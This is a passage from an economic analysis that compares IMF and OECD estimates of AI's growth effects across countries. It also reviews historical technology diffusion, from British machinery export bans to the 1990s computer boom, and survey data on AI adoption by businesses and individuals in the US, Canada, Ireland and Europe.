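| United States | near 0.95 | on its own | 5.4% (1.8%) | 0.53 (0.18) |
| United Kingdom, Israel | about 0.8 | other advanced economies | 4.7% (1.6%) | 0.46 (0.16) |
| Ireland | towards the top of the range | EU and Switzerland | 4.4% (1.5%) | 0.43 (0.15) |
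| Mexico | about 0.1 | emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% (1.1%) | 0.32 (0.11) |

The OECD figures for rich countries are higher partly because the team assumed larger productivity gains. The more important difference is that Mexico's group gains about 60% as much as the United States in the IMF model, while Mexico gains about a tenth as much as the United States in the OECD model.

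Mexico scores 0.53 on the IMF's AI preparedness index, 69% of the United States' 0.77. In the OECD model, Mexico's current AI use is about 3% of the American level, and the S-shaped adoption curve keeps it far behind for the next ten years. Neither figure measures what Mexican firms do with AI. Given the employer survey, their use relative to American firms' is probably between 3% and 69%.

The IMF also groups very different countries together. Ireland is in the same group as Bulgaria, and Canada, Japan and South Korea are in a group with Saudi Arabia. Readers can learn little from the results about any one of these countries, and nothing about how it would fare if its own firms fell behind the rest of the group.

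Cerutti and colleagues find that the dollar loses value in real terms, which could help neighbours. AI makes American services such as health care and education much more productive, and wages rise throughout the American economy because workers can change sectors. American factories and farms have to pay the higher wages too, although AI helps them less, and the weaker dollar keeps their exports competitive. It would also make those exports cheaper for foreigners, so GDP figures could slightly understate the gain in purchasing power for people in Mexico or Canada. However, Mexican and Canadian exporters would find it harder to compete.

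In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China to represent limits on access to chips, data and AI technology. GDP in these countries is about 1 percentage point lower on average than in the high case, while GDP in advanced economies barely changes. Mexico is in the restricted group, but Canada, the EU and Japan keep full access, so the scenario does not estimate how much GDP the United States' richer allies would lose if it restricted their access.

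The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* in 2025. The study covers AI and short-run growth in 56 economies and 16 industries. It combines American data on how much each industry relies on knowledge work with the IMF's preparedness index. Cerutti and colleagues use the same index, so any agreement between the two studies about which countries will benefit is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

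### What the models leave out

Both models use old evidence about what AI can do. The OECD team's task ratings describe language models from 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. Newer experiments on legal work found gains of 34% to 140%. Because the OECD team's formula multiplies its inputs, replacing the 30% gain with 60% would double each industry's gain. The US gain would rise to roughly 1.9 points a year and Mexico's to 0.2, so the gap between them would also double.

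The formula also caps the gains. Even if AI use rose from zero to its ceiling of 80% of firms, an industry where AI could help with half the tasks would gain only 12% (30% × 0.5 × 0.8). The model can't represent a world in which AI does most work or speeds up scientific research. It also leaves out robots, which could make a big difference to Germany, Japan and South Korea because of their large manufacturing industries.

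The trade tables date from 2019, and many firms have moved more of their work online since the pandemic. Countries may now import more of the services that AI makes cheaper, in which case the model understates the effects of trade. Recent trade barriers have the opposite effect, and they could matter more for Mexico and Canada, which depend heavily on the American market.

Neither model includes the companies that sell AI. In the OECD model, firms get their AI for free. If British firms paid American AI companies a fifth of what they gained, as the accountants in the Toronto example did, Britain's gain would fall from about 0.8 points a year to about 0.65, and some of the difference would become American income. Filippucci and colleagues argue that competition will keep AI cheap, noting that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about 80% in two years. Their assumption is reasonable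 for now, but the model can't show what would happen if a few sellers gained the power to raise prices.

The models also leave out foreign ownership of the firms that use AI. Cerutti and colleagues state that their model has none, and in the main OECD scenarios a country's households earn the income from all the capital located there. This makes Ireland's high estimate hard to interpret. If an American-owned software company in Dublin becomes more productive, much of the extra profit belongs to its American shareholders, but it counts as Irish income in the model.

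Workers in both models stay in their own country. The OECD model also keeps the share of people with jobs constant, and the IMF model has no unemployment. Neither model can therefore show Canada losing a skilled programmer who moves to Seattle for a higher salary, or a Mexican call centre closing because its American client has switched to AI. The loss of income from such a closure could last for years.

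IMF economists covered some of these omissions in a December 2025 workshop with outside AI experts. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report what about 50 participants expected over five years. The participants assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They discussed a "baseline" scenario, in which regulation, skills shortages and public resistance slow its use, and a "runaway" scenario, in which it spreads quickly through the whole economy.

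In both scenarios, participants expected advanced economies to gain the most, particularly the United States because the main AI companies are based there. They thought migration from poorer to richer countries would probably fall as AI reduced the demand for workers. In the baseline scenario, however, some people who lost their jobs to AI might move to countries where people were still needed for the same work. Robots could also lead companies to bring factories back to rich countries, which would threaten Mexico's exports more directly than anything in the two models.

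The participants also expected taxes on wages to raise less money, especially in countries that mainly buy AI from abroad. A government there would lose revenue when workers lost their jobs, and it would struggle to replace it by taxing profits that AI companies earned elsewhere. Barhoumi and colleagues don't estimate the size of these effects. The only cross-country GDP figures in their report come from the model by Cerutti and colleagues.

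## How past technologies spread from the leading country

The OECD team's scenarios assume that AI will spread at the pace of electricity, computers or mobile phones. Economists have long records of how these and much older technologies spread from the countries that first used them. Since about 1800, the delay before a new technology reaches other countries has become much shorter. But many countries, including much of Europe in the computer age, get much less out of a technology once it arrives.

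### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country started using a technology 45 years after its invention. They calculated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

The date a technology arrives in a country shows little about how widely it is used afterwards, since a country with a single telephone exchange in its capital already counts as having adopted the telephone. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimated both the adoption lag and the intensity of use, using data on 25 technologies, from the mechanical spindle to the internet, in 139 countries.

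Comin and Mestieri dated a technology's arrival from the bend in each country's adoption curve, and measured how intensively the country used it from the height at which the curve settled, after allowing for income. Suppose the leader gets telephones in 1880. One neighbour gets them in 1900 and follows the leader's path exactly, 20 years behind. Another gets them in 1880 but only ever installs half as many lines as the leader, relative to its income. In 1920 the two neighbours might have the same number of lines. But use grows very fast just after a technology arrives and then slows, so the late starter would still be catching up with the leader, while the other neighbour would be moving in parallel with the leader at half its level.

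The method works only if the curve bends the same way in every country. Comin and Mestieri tested this assumption and could not reject it in 94% of cases. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, often because a country's records began too late to show the bend.

On average, countries adopted a technology 42 years after its invention. The lag was 130 years for spindles, 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Even the leading country has a lag by this measure, so a neighbour's delay behind the leader is shorter than its full lag. The table shows values from the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted for 17 rich countries (which they call Western) and for the rest of the world.

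| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1920 | 17 years | 27 years | 33% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

The extra delay before new technologies reached countries outside the West fell from 42 years to 4, but the gap in how intensively countries used them kept widening. Average income in the West was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put the two technology trends into a growth model, which produced about three quarters of that increase. Slow arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity fell behind. Poor schools or weak courts could hold back both technology and income, so getting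 more computers into a poor country might not raise its income by as much as the model implies.

The widening gap is also less relevant to most of the United States' close allies, because the Western group includes Canada, Japan, Britain and most of western Europe. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity relative to the group's average, so their trend can't show whether the other members fell behind the United States. Mexico, Ireland and South Korea are outside the group, and Mexico fits the pattern best of the three.

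For any single technology, countries tend to catch up. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences in use shrink by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. Catch-up was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. This is compatible with the table, because the gap in each technology can narrow even if newer technologies settle at a wider gap. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another.

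Some recent technologies have not followed this pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* extended the data to 31 technologies for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. It found that 4G mobile networks took only two years to reach the average country. Developing countries' intensity of use was 135% of rich countries' level for 4G and 98% for 3G, compared with about 44% for the internet.

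The 4G figure counts people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Mobile networks are the only technologies in the data that date from after 1990. Fink and colleagues have good evidence that poorer countries can build a new network quickly, but much weaker evidence that their firms make as much use of it as firms in richer countries do.

### Britain's attempt to keep its technology

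Britain led the Industrial Revolution and spent decades trying to stop its methods from spreading. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1718. Between 1774 and 1786 it banned exports of textile machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. It lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the last controls on machinery in 1843.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces Britain's restrictions on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the policy. It concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Samuel Mearbeck, who took a set of cutlery tools to Boston, wrote to his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line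 of verse blaming whoever imposes the oath.

Machines were harder to hide than tools, but smugglers exported them too. Charles Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) cites evidence that insurance on illegally exported machinery cost 30% to 40%. The ban therefore worked much like an export tax of that size on machines small enough to fit in a smuggler's boat. That would have put off some buyers, but a mill owner who expected a machine to double his workers' output would still have wanted it.

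Workers who knew how to build the machines were even more useful. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, started making spinning machinery with his sons in French-occupied Belgium in 1799, and in 1817 his son John set up a large industrial works in Liège. Belgium became the first country in continental Europe to industrialise. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* describes the Cockerills as one of many examples of British workers who slipped abroad. After 1824, British engineers could legally move to Liège and build machines there that they were still forbidden to export.

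Foreign governments also recruited skilled British workers. For several decades in the eighteenth century, the French government employed John Holker, a Catholic exile from near Manchester, to collect English tools and samples and to lure English workmen to France. According to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history by the European industrial heritage network ERIH, Parliament passed a series of its bans in response. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes similar efforts in the early United States and in Japan after 1868, where governments smuggled blueprints and machines, hired British engineers and subsidised firms that adopted British methods.

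A follower country's trade barriers could also draw in technology. *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* (Bensimon, 2019) describes hundreds of lacemakers from the English East Midlands who moved to northern France, especially Calais. Their machines gave them a lead over French competitors, and working in France let them avoid import duties and the cost of smuggling.

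Nobody has a good estimate of how much the British bans slowed the spread of technology. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus doubts that they mattered much. Mills in New England took up ring spinning and the fully automatic loom long before Lancashire did. French mills looked backward by comparison, with few spindles per worker. France and New England had faced the same bans, so something else must explain most of the difference between them.

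Whether a technology spread may have depended partly on whether people could read about it. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) compared countries and colonies in the late nineteenth century. They found that exports shifted towards the industries that British inventions could help most only where technical knowledge was available in the local language. In Japan, they found this shift only after the government had translated a huge amount of technical knowledge into Japanese. By then, Britain's bans on exporting machinery had been gone for decades, and Japanese firms could buy the machines.

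### What trade did to the followers

Cheap British goods reached other countries more easily than British production methods did, which helped people who bought cotton cloth and hurt people who made it. The long-run effect of trade with the leading country may have depended on whether its technology spread too.

*Trade, Technology, and the Great Divergence* (O'Rourke, Rahman and Taylor, 2019) models two regions that start out almost the same, except that one has more unskilled workers. In one version, each region can use only the technology it invents. Trade then pushes the region with more unskilled workers into making goods that need little schooling. Families there have more children and educate them less, the prices of the region's exports fall, and its living standards fall far behind. In the other version, each region can also use the other's inventions. Incomes may still diverge at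 first, because the leading region's inventions suit educated workers, but they eventually converge.

This is a simulation of a possible history, with assumptions chosen to fit the broad facts. The effect on family size has little relevance to Canada or Germany today. The more general lesson is that the same trade can hold a country back or help it catch up, depending on its access to technology, as with the service exporter in the earlier example.

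Napoleon's wars with Britain provide a test of what happens when a follower is shielded from the leader's exports. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász studied cotton spinning across the French Empire from 1803 to 1815. Despite the blockade of British trade, goods still got in by roundabout routes. This raised the cost of British yarn much more in some regions than in others, for reasons unrelated to how promising their spinners were. The better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity. Long after the wars, they still had more mechanised spinning and higher output per head.

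Juhász compares regions within one empire, so the result doesn't show that protection made France as a whole richer. Consumers paid more for cloth during the wars, and Pseudoerasmus notes that French spinning was still far less productive than British spinning half a century later. French spinners could also obtain the machines, and Juhász and Steinwender cite work suggesting that protecting an infant industry achieved little in places without access to the technology.

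### The computer and internet boom

By the 1990s the United States readily exported its machines, and other rich countries could buy them almost immediately. A bank in Frankfurt could order the same computers and much of the same software as a bank in New York. Yet the economists Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer found that growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.2% a year between 1973 and 1995 to 2.3% between 1995 and 2006. Over the same periods, growth in the 15 countries that then made up the EU slowed from 2.4% to 1.5%. Other estimates put the American increase as high as 1.5 percentage points.

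If output per hour had grown as fast in Europe as in the United States after 1995, it would have been about 9% higher in Europe by 2006 than it was. Some of the difference had little to do with computers. Europe had been growing quickly partly because it was still catching up after the Second World War, and that catch-up was ending. Several countries also brought more low-skilled people into work, which lowers average productivity even though it raises income. But American productivity growth sped up mainly in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade, and the same industries in Europe mostly didn't speed up.

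American firms might have benefited from conditions in the United States, such as its large market or looser rules on building big shops, or they might have been better at using computers wherever they operated. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, tested this by looking at American-owned workplaces in Britain, which had the same customers, planning rules and employment law as other workplaces there. If the advantage came from conditions in the United States, it should have disappeared in Britain.

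Bloom and colleagues found that American-owned workplaces in Britain got more output from their computers than workplaces owned by British companies or by multinationals from other countries. The advantage was largest in the industries behind the American productivity boom. The study also looked at takeovers, to check whether American companies had simply bought the best British workplaces. The workplaces that American companies took over were no better at using computers beforehand but improved afterwards. Those that other foreign companies took over did not improve in the same way.

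They then matched data on computers in European firms with a survey of how the firms were run. American multinationals scored higher on people management, which covered promoting and rewarding good workers and retraining or removing poor ones. This explained most of their advantage with computers. One possible reason is that computers change what each worker should be doing, and firms that can easily move people around benefit sooner. Bloom and colleagues estimate that people management accounts for about half of the difference in productivity growth between the United States and Europe over the decade.

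The evidence on takeovers is fairly strong, because it comes from tracking the same workplaces over time. The evidence on management is weaker, because management styles were not randomly assigned and well-run firms may have had other strengths that the survey missed. Extending the result from multinationals to whole economies adds uncertainty, and still leaves half the gap unexplained.

The American boom also ended in the mid-2000s, when productivity growth fell back towards its earlier rate. A decade of growth about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year faster left output per hour 10% to 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. This was a large but one-off rise in the level of productivity.

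### What the leader's research is worth abroad

Trade in computers also spread the benefits of research across borders. A German factory that bought an American computer benefited from the research behind it without paying the full cost of that research. Ideas can also spread without a sale, through journals, engineers and copying.

In an influential 1995 paper, David Coe and Elhanan Helpman tried to measure these spillovers across 22 rich countries from 1971 to 1990. For each country, they added up its trading partners' accumulated research, weighting each partner by its share of the country's imports. They then estimated how total factor productivity (TFP) moved with this foreign research and with the country's own. They found that around a quarter of the total benefit of research in the seven largest rich economies went to their trading partners.

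In 1998, Wolfgang Keller replaced the real import shares that Coe and Helpman had used as weights with random ones, and the estimated spillovers were about as large. This suggests that Coe and Helpman had found productivity rising along with world research in general, and could not tell how much of the benefit came through imports. A more basic problem is that research and productivity both rise over time for many reasons. A scientific advance might raise productivity in Canada and lead the United States to spend more on research, even if American research did not help Canada.

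Some later economists have put idea flows directly into trade models. In Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, producers come up with new methods partly by learning from the firms that sell to their country:

productivity of a new method = original contribution × (productivity of the firm learned from)^β

The exponent β, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly producers learn from others. At β = 0, they learn nothing. At β = 0.5, learning from a firm that is four times as productive makes the new method twice as good on average. Trade makes goods cheaper and also changes whom a country's producers learn from.

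Buera and Oberfield ran the model with trade data from 1962 to 2000. In their preferred version, the gains from trade were more than twice as large as in a model without learning. Trade and learning together could account for over a third of total factor productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan.

The gains from learning are largest for countries that start out closed, since their first imports tend to come from the world's most productive firms. Canada and Ireland, which already import a lot, would learn less from opening up further. But the strength of this learning, β, is hard to observe, and Buera and Oberfield mostly tried different values to see which fitted countries' productivity growth. The OECD team faced the same problem when choosing how strongly Mexican firms learn from American suppliers.

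De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) examined causation more directly in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They started from an earlier study of why Congress changed the research budgets of five large agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, between 1947 and 2019. They kept only the changes that weren't a response to the state of the economy, and removed whatever part recent economic and technological trends could have predicted. Then they tracked total factor productivity in 69 other countries for 15 years after each change, using data for 1980 to 2019.

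An increase in research funding equal to 1% of the US government's accumulated research raised total factor productivity abroad by about 1% after 12 years. Non-defence research had longer-lasting effects than defence research, which often stays secret.

The effects of non-defence research also differed between rich and poorer countries. In 23 rich countries, TFP rose by up to 0.7% after seven years, and then the gain faded. In 40 countries outside the OECD, TFP barely changed for nine years, then climbed to about 1% above its previous path by year 15.

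De Souza and colleagues compared the gains at home and abroad by weighting each group's TFP gain by the size of its economy, adding up the gains over 15 years, and discounting later years by 7% a year. For every $100 that the United States gained from non-defence research, the other countries gained $77 to $122, depending on which years' GDP the researchers used as weights. The United States therefore captured 45% to 57% of the combined benefit.

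The true American share may be lower. De Souza and colleagues used a measure of American TFP that covers only businesses and corrects for idle machines and workers, which they couldn't do for the other countries. When they measured American TFP the same way as the other countries' TFP, the American share fell to between 30% and 42%.

The fading gain in rich countries may partly reflect how TFP is measured. Businesses there responded to American research by doing more of their own, and their accumulated research was up to 1.2% higher after 11 years. National accounts in these countries treat research as investment, so statisticians subtract much of its effect when calculating TFP. GDP per head rose considerably more than TFP.

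This is better evidence than Coe and Helpman's, though it can't rule out every worldwide scientific trend that might have affected both Congress and foreign firms. It also covers only research that the United States funds outside defence, much of which ends up in journals that anyone can read. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep most of their training details private. Their customers abroad will still benefit, but there is no good reason to assume that half the gains from private AI research will go to foreigners.

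### What carries over to AI

The long delays in the historical data came largely from the need to build new infrastructure, such as power stations and wiring for electricity and roads for cars. Firms in rich countries already have the computers and internet connections to use an AI model that runs in an American data centre, so a company in Dublin can start using it on the day of its release. The adoption lag for AI could therefore be close to zero in a country with full access.

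That speed depends on the supplier's permission in a way that the spread of nineteenth-century machinery did not. A spinning machine smuggled out of Manchester kept working, and the mechanic who came with it could build another. An American company can cut off a foreign customer's access to a model in seconds. An open-weight model is more like the smuggled machine, because a firm that has downloaded it can keep running it.

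The computer boom of 1995 to 2005 is the best guide to what might happen after AI arrives, since it involved rich countries that could all buy the same technology. European firms had the computers but got less out of them than American firms did. If AI also requires firms to reorganise, as the OECD team expects, Britain and Ireland may benefit from their many American-owned workplaces, which can bring in American ways of working. The adjustment could take longer at Japanese companies with jobs for life and promotion by seniority.

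The spread of computers in the 1990s may be a poor guide to the spread of generative AI. The United States led in both making and using computers, but it is behind many other countries in the share of people who use generative AI. This is only weak evidence, since someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as a user.

AI could also remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Meiji Japan needed its government to translate technical knowledge into Japanese, whereas a current model can explain an English manual in Japanese and answer questions about it. It can also write the software that connects a firm's old systems, which used to take a team of consultants. A poorly managed small company might get competent advice on how to reorganise, but it would still need someone willing to act on that advice.

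Finally, AI may become good enough that a firm doesn't have to reorganise for its customers to benefit. An Irish insurer that doesn't change how it works could lose its business to a new company that uses AI for nearly everything. Irish households would get cheaper insurance either way. Whether the wages and profits stayed in Ireland would depend on where the new company was based and who owned it.

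## How far firms outside the United States use AI, and what they gain

About a quarter of American businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026. The latest official figures for Canada, Britain, Ireland and the EU are around a fifth, and some of the difference comes from when and how statisticians asked. In several of these countries, a larger share of people use AI than in the United States. There is much less evidence that AI use has raised national productivity in any country, including the United States.

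### Official counts of businesses

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share that had rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In Canada the share rose from 6.1% in spring 2024 to 19.2% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). One-fifth of EU businesses use AI, according to data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in the Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes the Irish figure. Britain's Office for National Statistics last reported about 23% in September 2025.

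| Economy | Businesses using AI | Period | What counts as use | Smallest businesses included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.6% | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 1 employee |
| Canada | 19.2% | 12 months to spring 2026 | Producing goods or delivering services | 1 employee |
| Ireland | 20.2% | 2025 | Any AI technology | 10 employees |
| EU average | 20.0% | 2025 | Any AI technology | 10 employees |

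The EU average hides a very wide range, from 42% in Denmark and 37.8% in Finland to 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania.

The American figure jumped partly because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes a plumber using a chatbot to write advertisements. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots both versions. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, about 12% answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026.

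Statistics Canada still uses the narrower wording, so the fairest comparison with the United States comes from mid-2025, when both countries used it. About 9% of American businesses were using AI then, based on figures from the Federal Reserve (2026), compared with 12.2% of Canadian businesses. Canada's question covers the previous 12 months and the American one only the previous two weeks, so the Canadian figure also includes businesses that tried AI and then stopped. Even so, these figures give no reason to think that Canadian businesses were behind. In spring 2026 the two countries were about level, at 19.2% in Canada and 17% to 20% in the United States, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), although the American question had become broader by then.

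Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has required the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", which will soon make comparisons over time harder.

### Why other surveys find three times as much

Some surveys put business use far above a quarter. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Kitson (2026), in *Ireland leads Europe in AI adoption*, reports a survey for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services. It found that 65% of Irish companies and 64% of British ones used AI. The Irish figure is more than three times the official one.

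Firm size explains part of the difference. If a town has nine cafés with ten staff each and one factory with 110, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of workers are employed by a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of workers. In Ireland, 57.7% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 17.2% of small ones.

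Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whom they cover. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three well-known estimates. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents work at organisations that regularly use AI, but 36% of them work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp finds that 55.9% of its American business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its customers are not typical businesses.

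Workers also use AI that their employers don't count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. The nearest Canadian figure is 35.9% of workers in the year to March 2026, from Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* This is the best sign that Canada is slightly behind, because the Canadian figure is lower even though it covers a whole year.

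### Countries that use more AI than the country that builds it

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used a generative AI product. It starts from anonymised data on Windows and its other products, then adjusts for how many people in each country use other companies' devices and how many are online. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from two news reports, Al Bayan's Arabic-language *UAE Leads the World in Generative AI Use at 73.3%* (2026) and IT Home's Chinese-language *Microsoft Report: Global Working-Age AI Adoption Reaches 18.8%* (2026). Neither news report gives a new figure for Britain.

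| Economy | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 42.2% | – |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Canada | 35.0% | 37.3% | 38.5% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Japan | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |

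The United States ranked 21st in the world in both quarters of 2026, up from the 24th place that Stanford HAI reported. People in Ireland are about one and a half times as likely to use generative AI as people in the United States.

The measure could overstate or understate AI use in particular countries. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), it covers only certain AI websites and apps, and leaves out AI inside other software, such as office programs. If American companies have built more AI into the systems their staff already use, Microsoft's figure for the United States is too low. The measure also counts a student who asked one question in June the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

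Data from AI developers on how much people use their products can rank countries differently. In September 2025, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. The ratio was about 3.6 for the United States and 2.9 for Canada, whereas Microsoft ranks Canada higher. Claude is popular with programmers, so this may mean that a smaller share of Americans than Canadians use AI, but those who do use it more. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to the intensity of use, which mattered most for earlier technologies.

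Better models seem to have sped up adoption in Asia. The share using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft links this to large improvements in the models' Korean and Japanese. Accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% with earlier models to over 90% with recent ones, and use in South Korea jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Other things changed in the same months, including government policy in Japan, so the timing is only suggestive evidence that better models caused the increases.

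High use by people also does not guarantee high use by firms. Ireland ranks third in the world for use by people in Microsoft's second-quarter data, but its businesses are only average for the EU. Denmark is the reverse. In early 2026, 31.2% of people there used AI, about the same as in the United States, but 42% of Danish businesses used it in 2025. Even among American firms with 250 or more employees, only 40.7% reported using AI in October 2026. Danish businesses may be answering a broader question, though wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

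### Canada and the United States

Canada is better placed than any other neighbour to share in American gains from AI. Most Canadian firms work in English, sell to American customers, and can buy the same AI subscriptions on the same day as American firms. Yet Canada has not kept up, which suggests that easy access is not enough for a neighbour to share in the leader's gains.

Canada's productivity has been falling behind that of the United States for decades. Carolyn Rogers of the Bank of Canada noted in a 2024 speech that the Canadian economy produced 88% as much value per hour as the American one in 1984 and 71% in 2022, an average loss of a little under half a percentage point a year. Statistics Canada's first estimates for 2023 showed output per hour in Canadian businesses falling by about 1.8%, the third annual fall in a row. American output per hour has grown by roughly 2% to 3% a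 year since then.

AI can't have caused a gap that opened in the 1980s, and the figures on business use suggest it hasn't caused much of the recent widening either. But whatever has held Canada back could also limit what it gains from AI.

Weak business investment is the explanation with the most support. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) lists it alongside falling business research spending, stalled patent applications and a small contribution from intangible assets such as software and data. It also summarises a study by the economists Jiang Li and Huju Liu of which firms adopted AI in 2019 and 2021. Firms that already used data analytics were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that didn't, and firms with advanced robots were 8 points more likely. If firms that have already invested are the ones that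 adopt AI, a country that invests little will have fewer firms ready for it.

Firm size probably matters as well. In spring 2026, 27.8% of Canadian businesses with 100 or more employees used AI, compared with 19.9% of those with one to four. In October, the American figures were 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 40.7% for larger firms and 23.3% for the smallest. Part of the difference is because the American survey came five months later and asked a broader question, but the gap between the two countries looks wider among large firms than among the smallest. Economists often note that Canada has fewer large firms, which would hold down both its productivity and its total AI use.

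The effect of competition is harder to test. Canadians buy banking, phone service and air travel from a handful of companies, and a company with little fear of losing customers has less reason to spend on new methods. Weak competition would also help explain the low investment, so both explanations can be true. Li and Liu found that Canadian-owned firms were, if anything, slightly less likely to use AI than foreign-owned ones. This fits the earlier British evidence that American-owned workplaces got more out of computers, though the Canadian correlation is weak.

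Industry mix explains less than people tend to assume. In Canada, 42.3% of businesses in information and culture and 40.4% in finance and insurance use AI, compared with 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in farming, forestry and fishing. But moving 5% of all Canadian businesses from an industry where 40% use AI to one where 9% do would lower the national figure by only about 1.5 percentage points. The oil industry also has very high output per worker, so Canada's dependence on it doesn't obviously lower average productivity.

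When Statistics Canada asked businesses about obstacles to using AI, 13.4% named security or privacy and 10.6% named cost, while 40% thought AI was not relevant to them. Some of the 40% are surely right, since a two-person roofing firm may have little use for a chatbot, but others may not have checked.

### How much of American productivity growth is AI

Neighbours can misjudge how far behind they are if they credit all recent American productivity growth to AI. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so recent growth of 2% to 3% is a real improvement. Part of the improvement could come from firms using AI, part from investment in data centres, and part from causes unrelated to AI, such as workers moving to better jobs after the pandemic.

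Firms report very little effect from AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives thought AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. Even if each of the other 11% gained a generous 5%, the average gain would be about 0.55% over three years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year.

An estimate based on hours of use gives a similar result. Executives in the survey used AI for about 1.5 hours a week. If a worker used it for as long and was 30% more productive in that time, as in the experiments behind the OECD team's model, the gain would be worth 0.45 hours, or 1.1% of a 40-hour week. About 41% of Americans used AI for work in late 2025. If they all gained this much, the national gain would be just under 0.5%, or 0.15 points a year over three years. At five hours of use a week, it would be about 0.5 points a year.

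By these rough estimates, AI use accounted for between 5% and 20% of American growth in output per hour up to early 2026. The estimates could be too low because they leave out new products, and because executives may not notice savings that staff don't report. They could be too high because workers may spend the time they save on things that don't increase sales. Neither estimate covers the more capable agents that firms have had since then.

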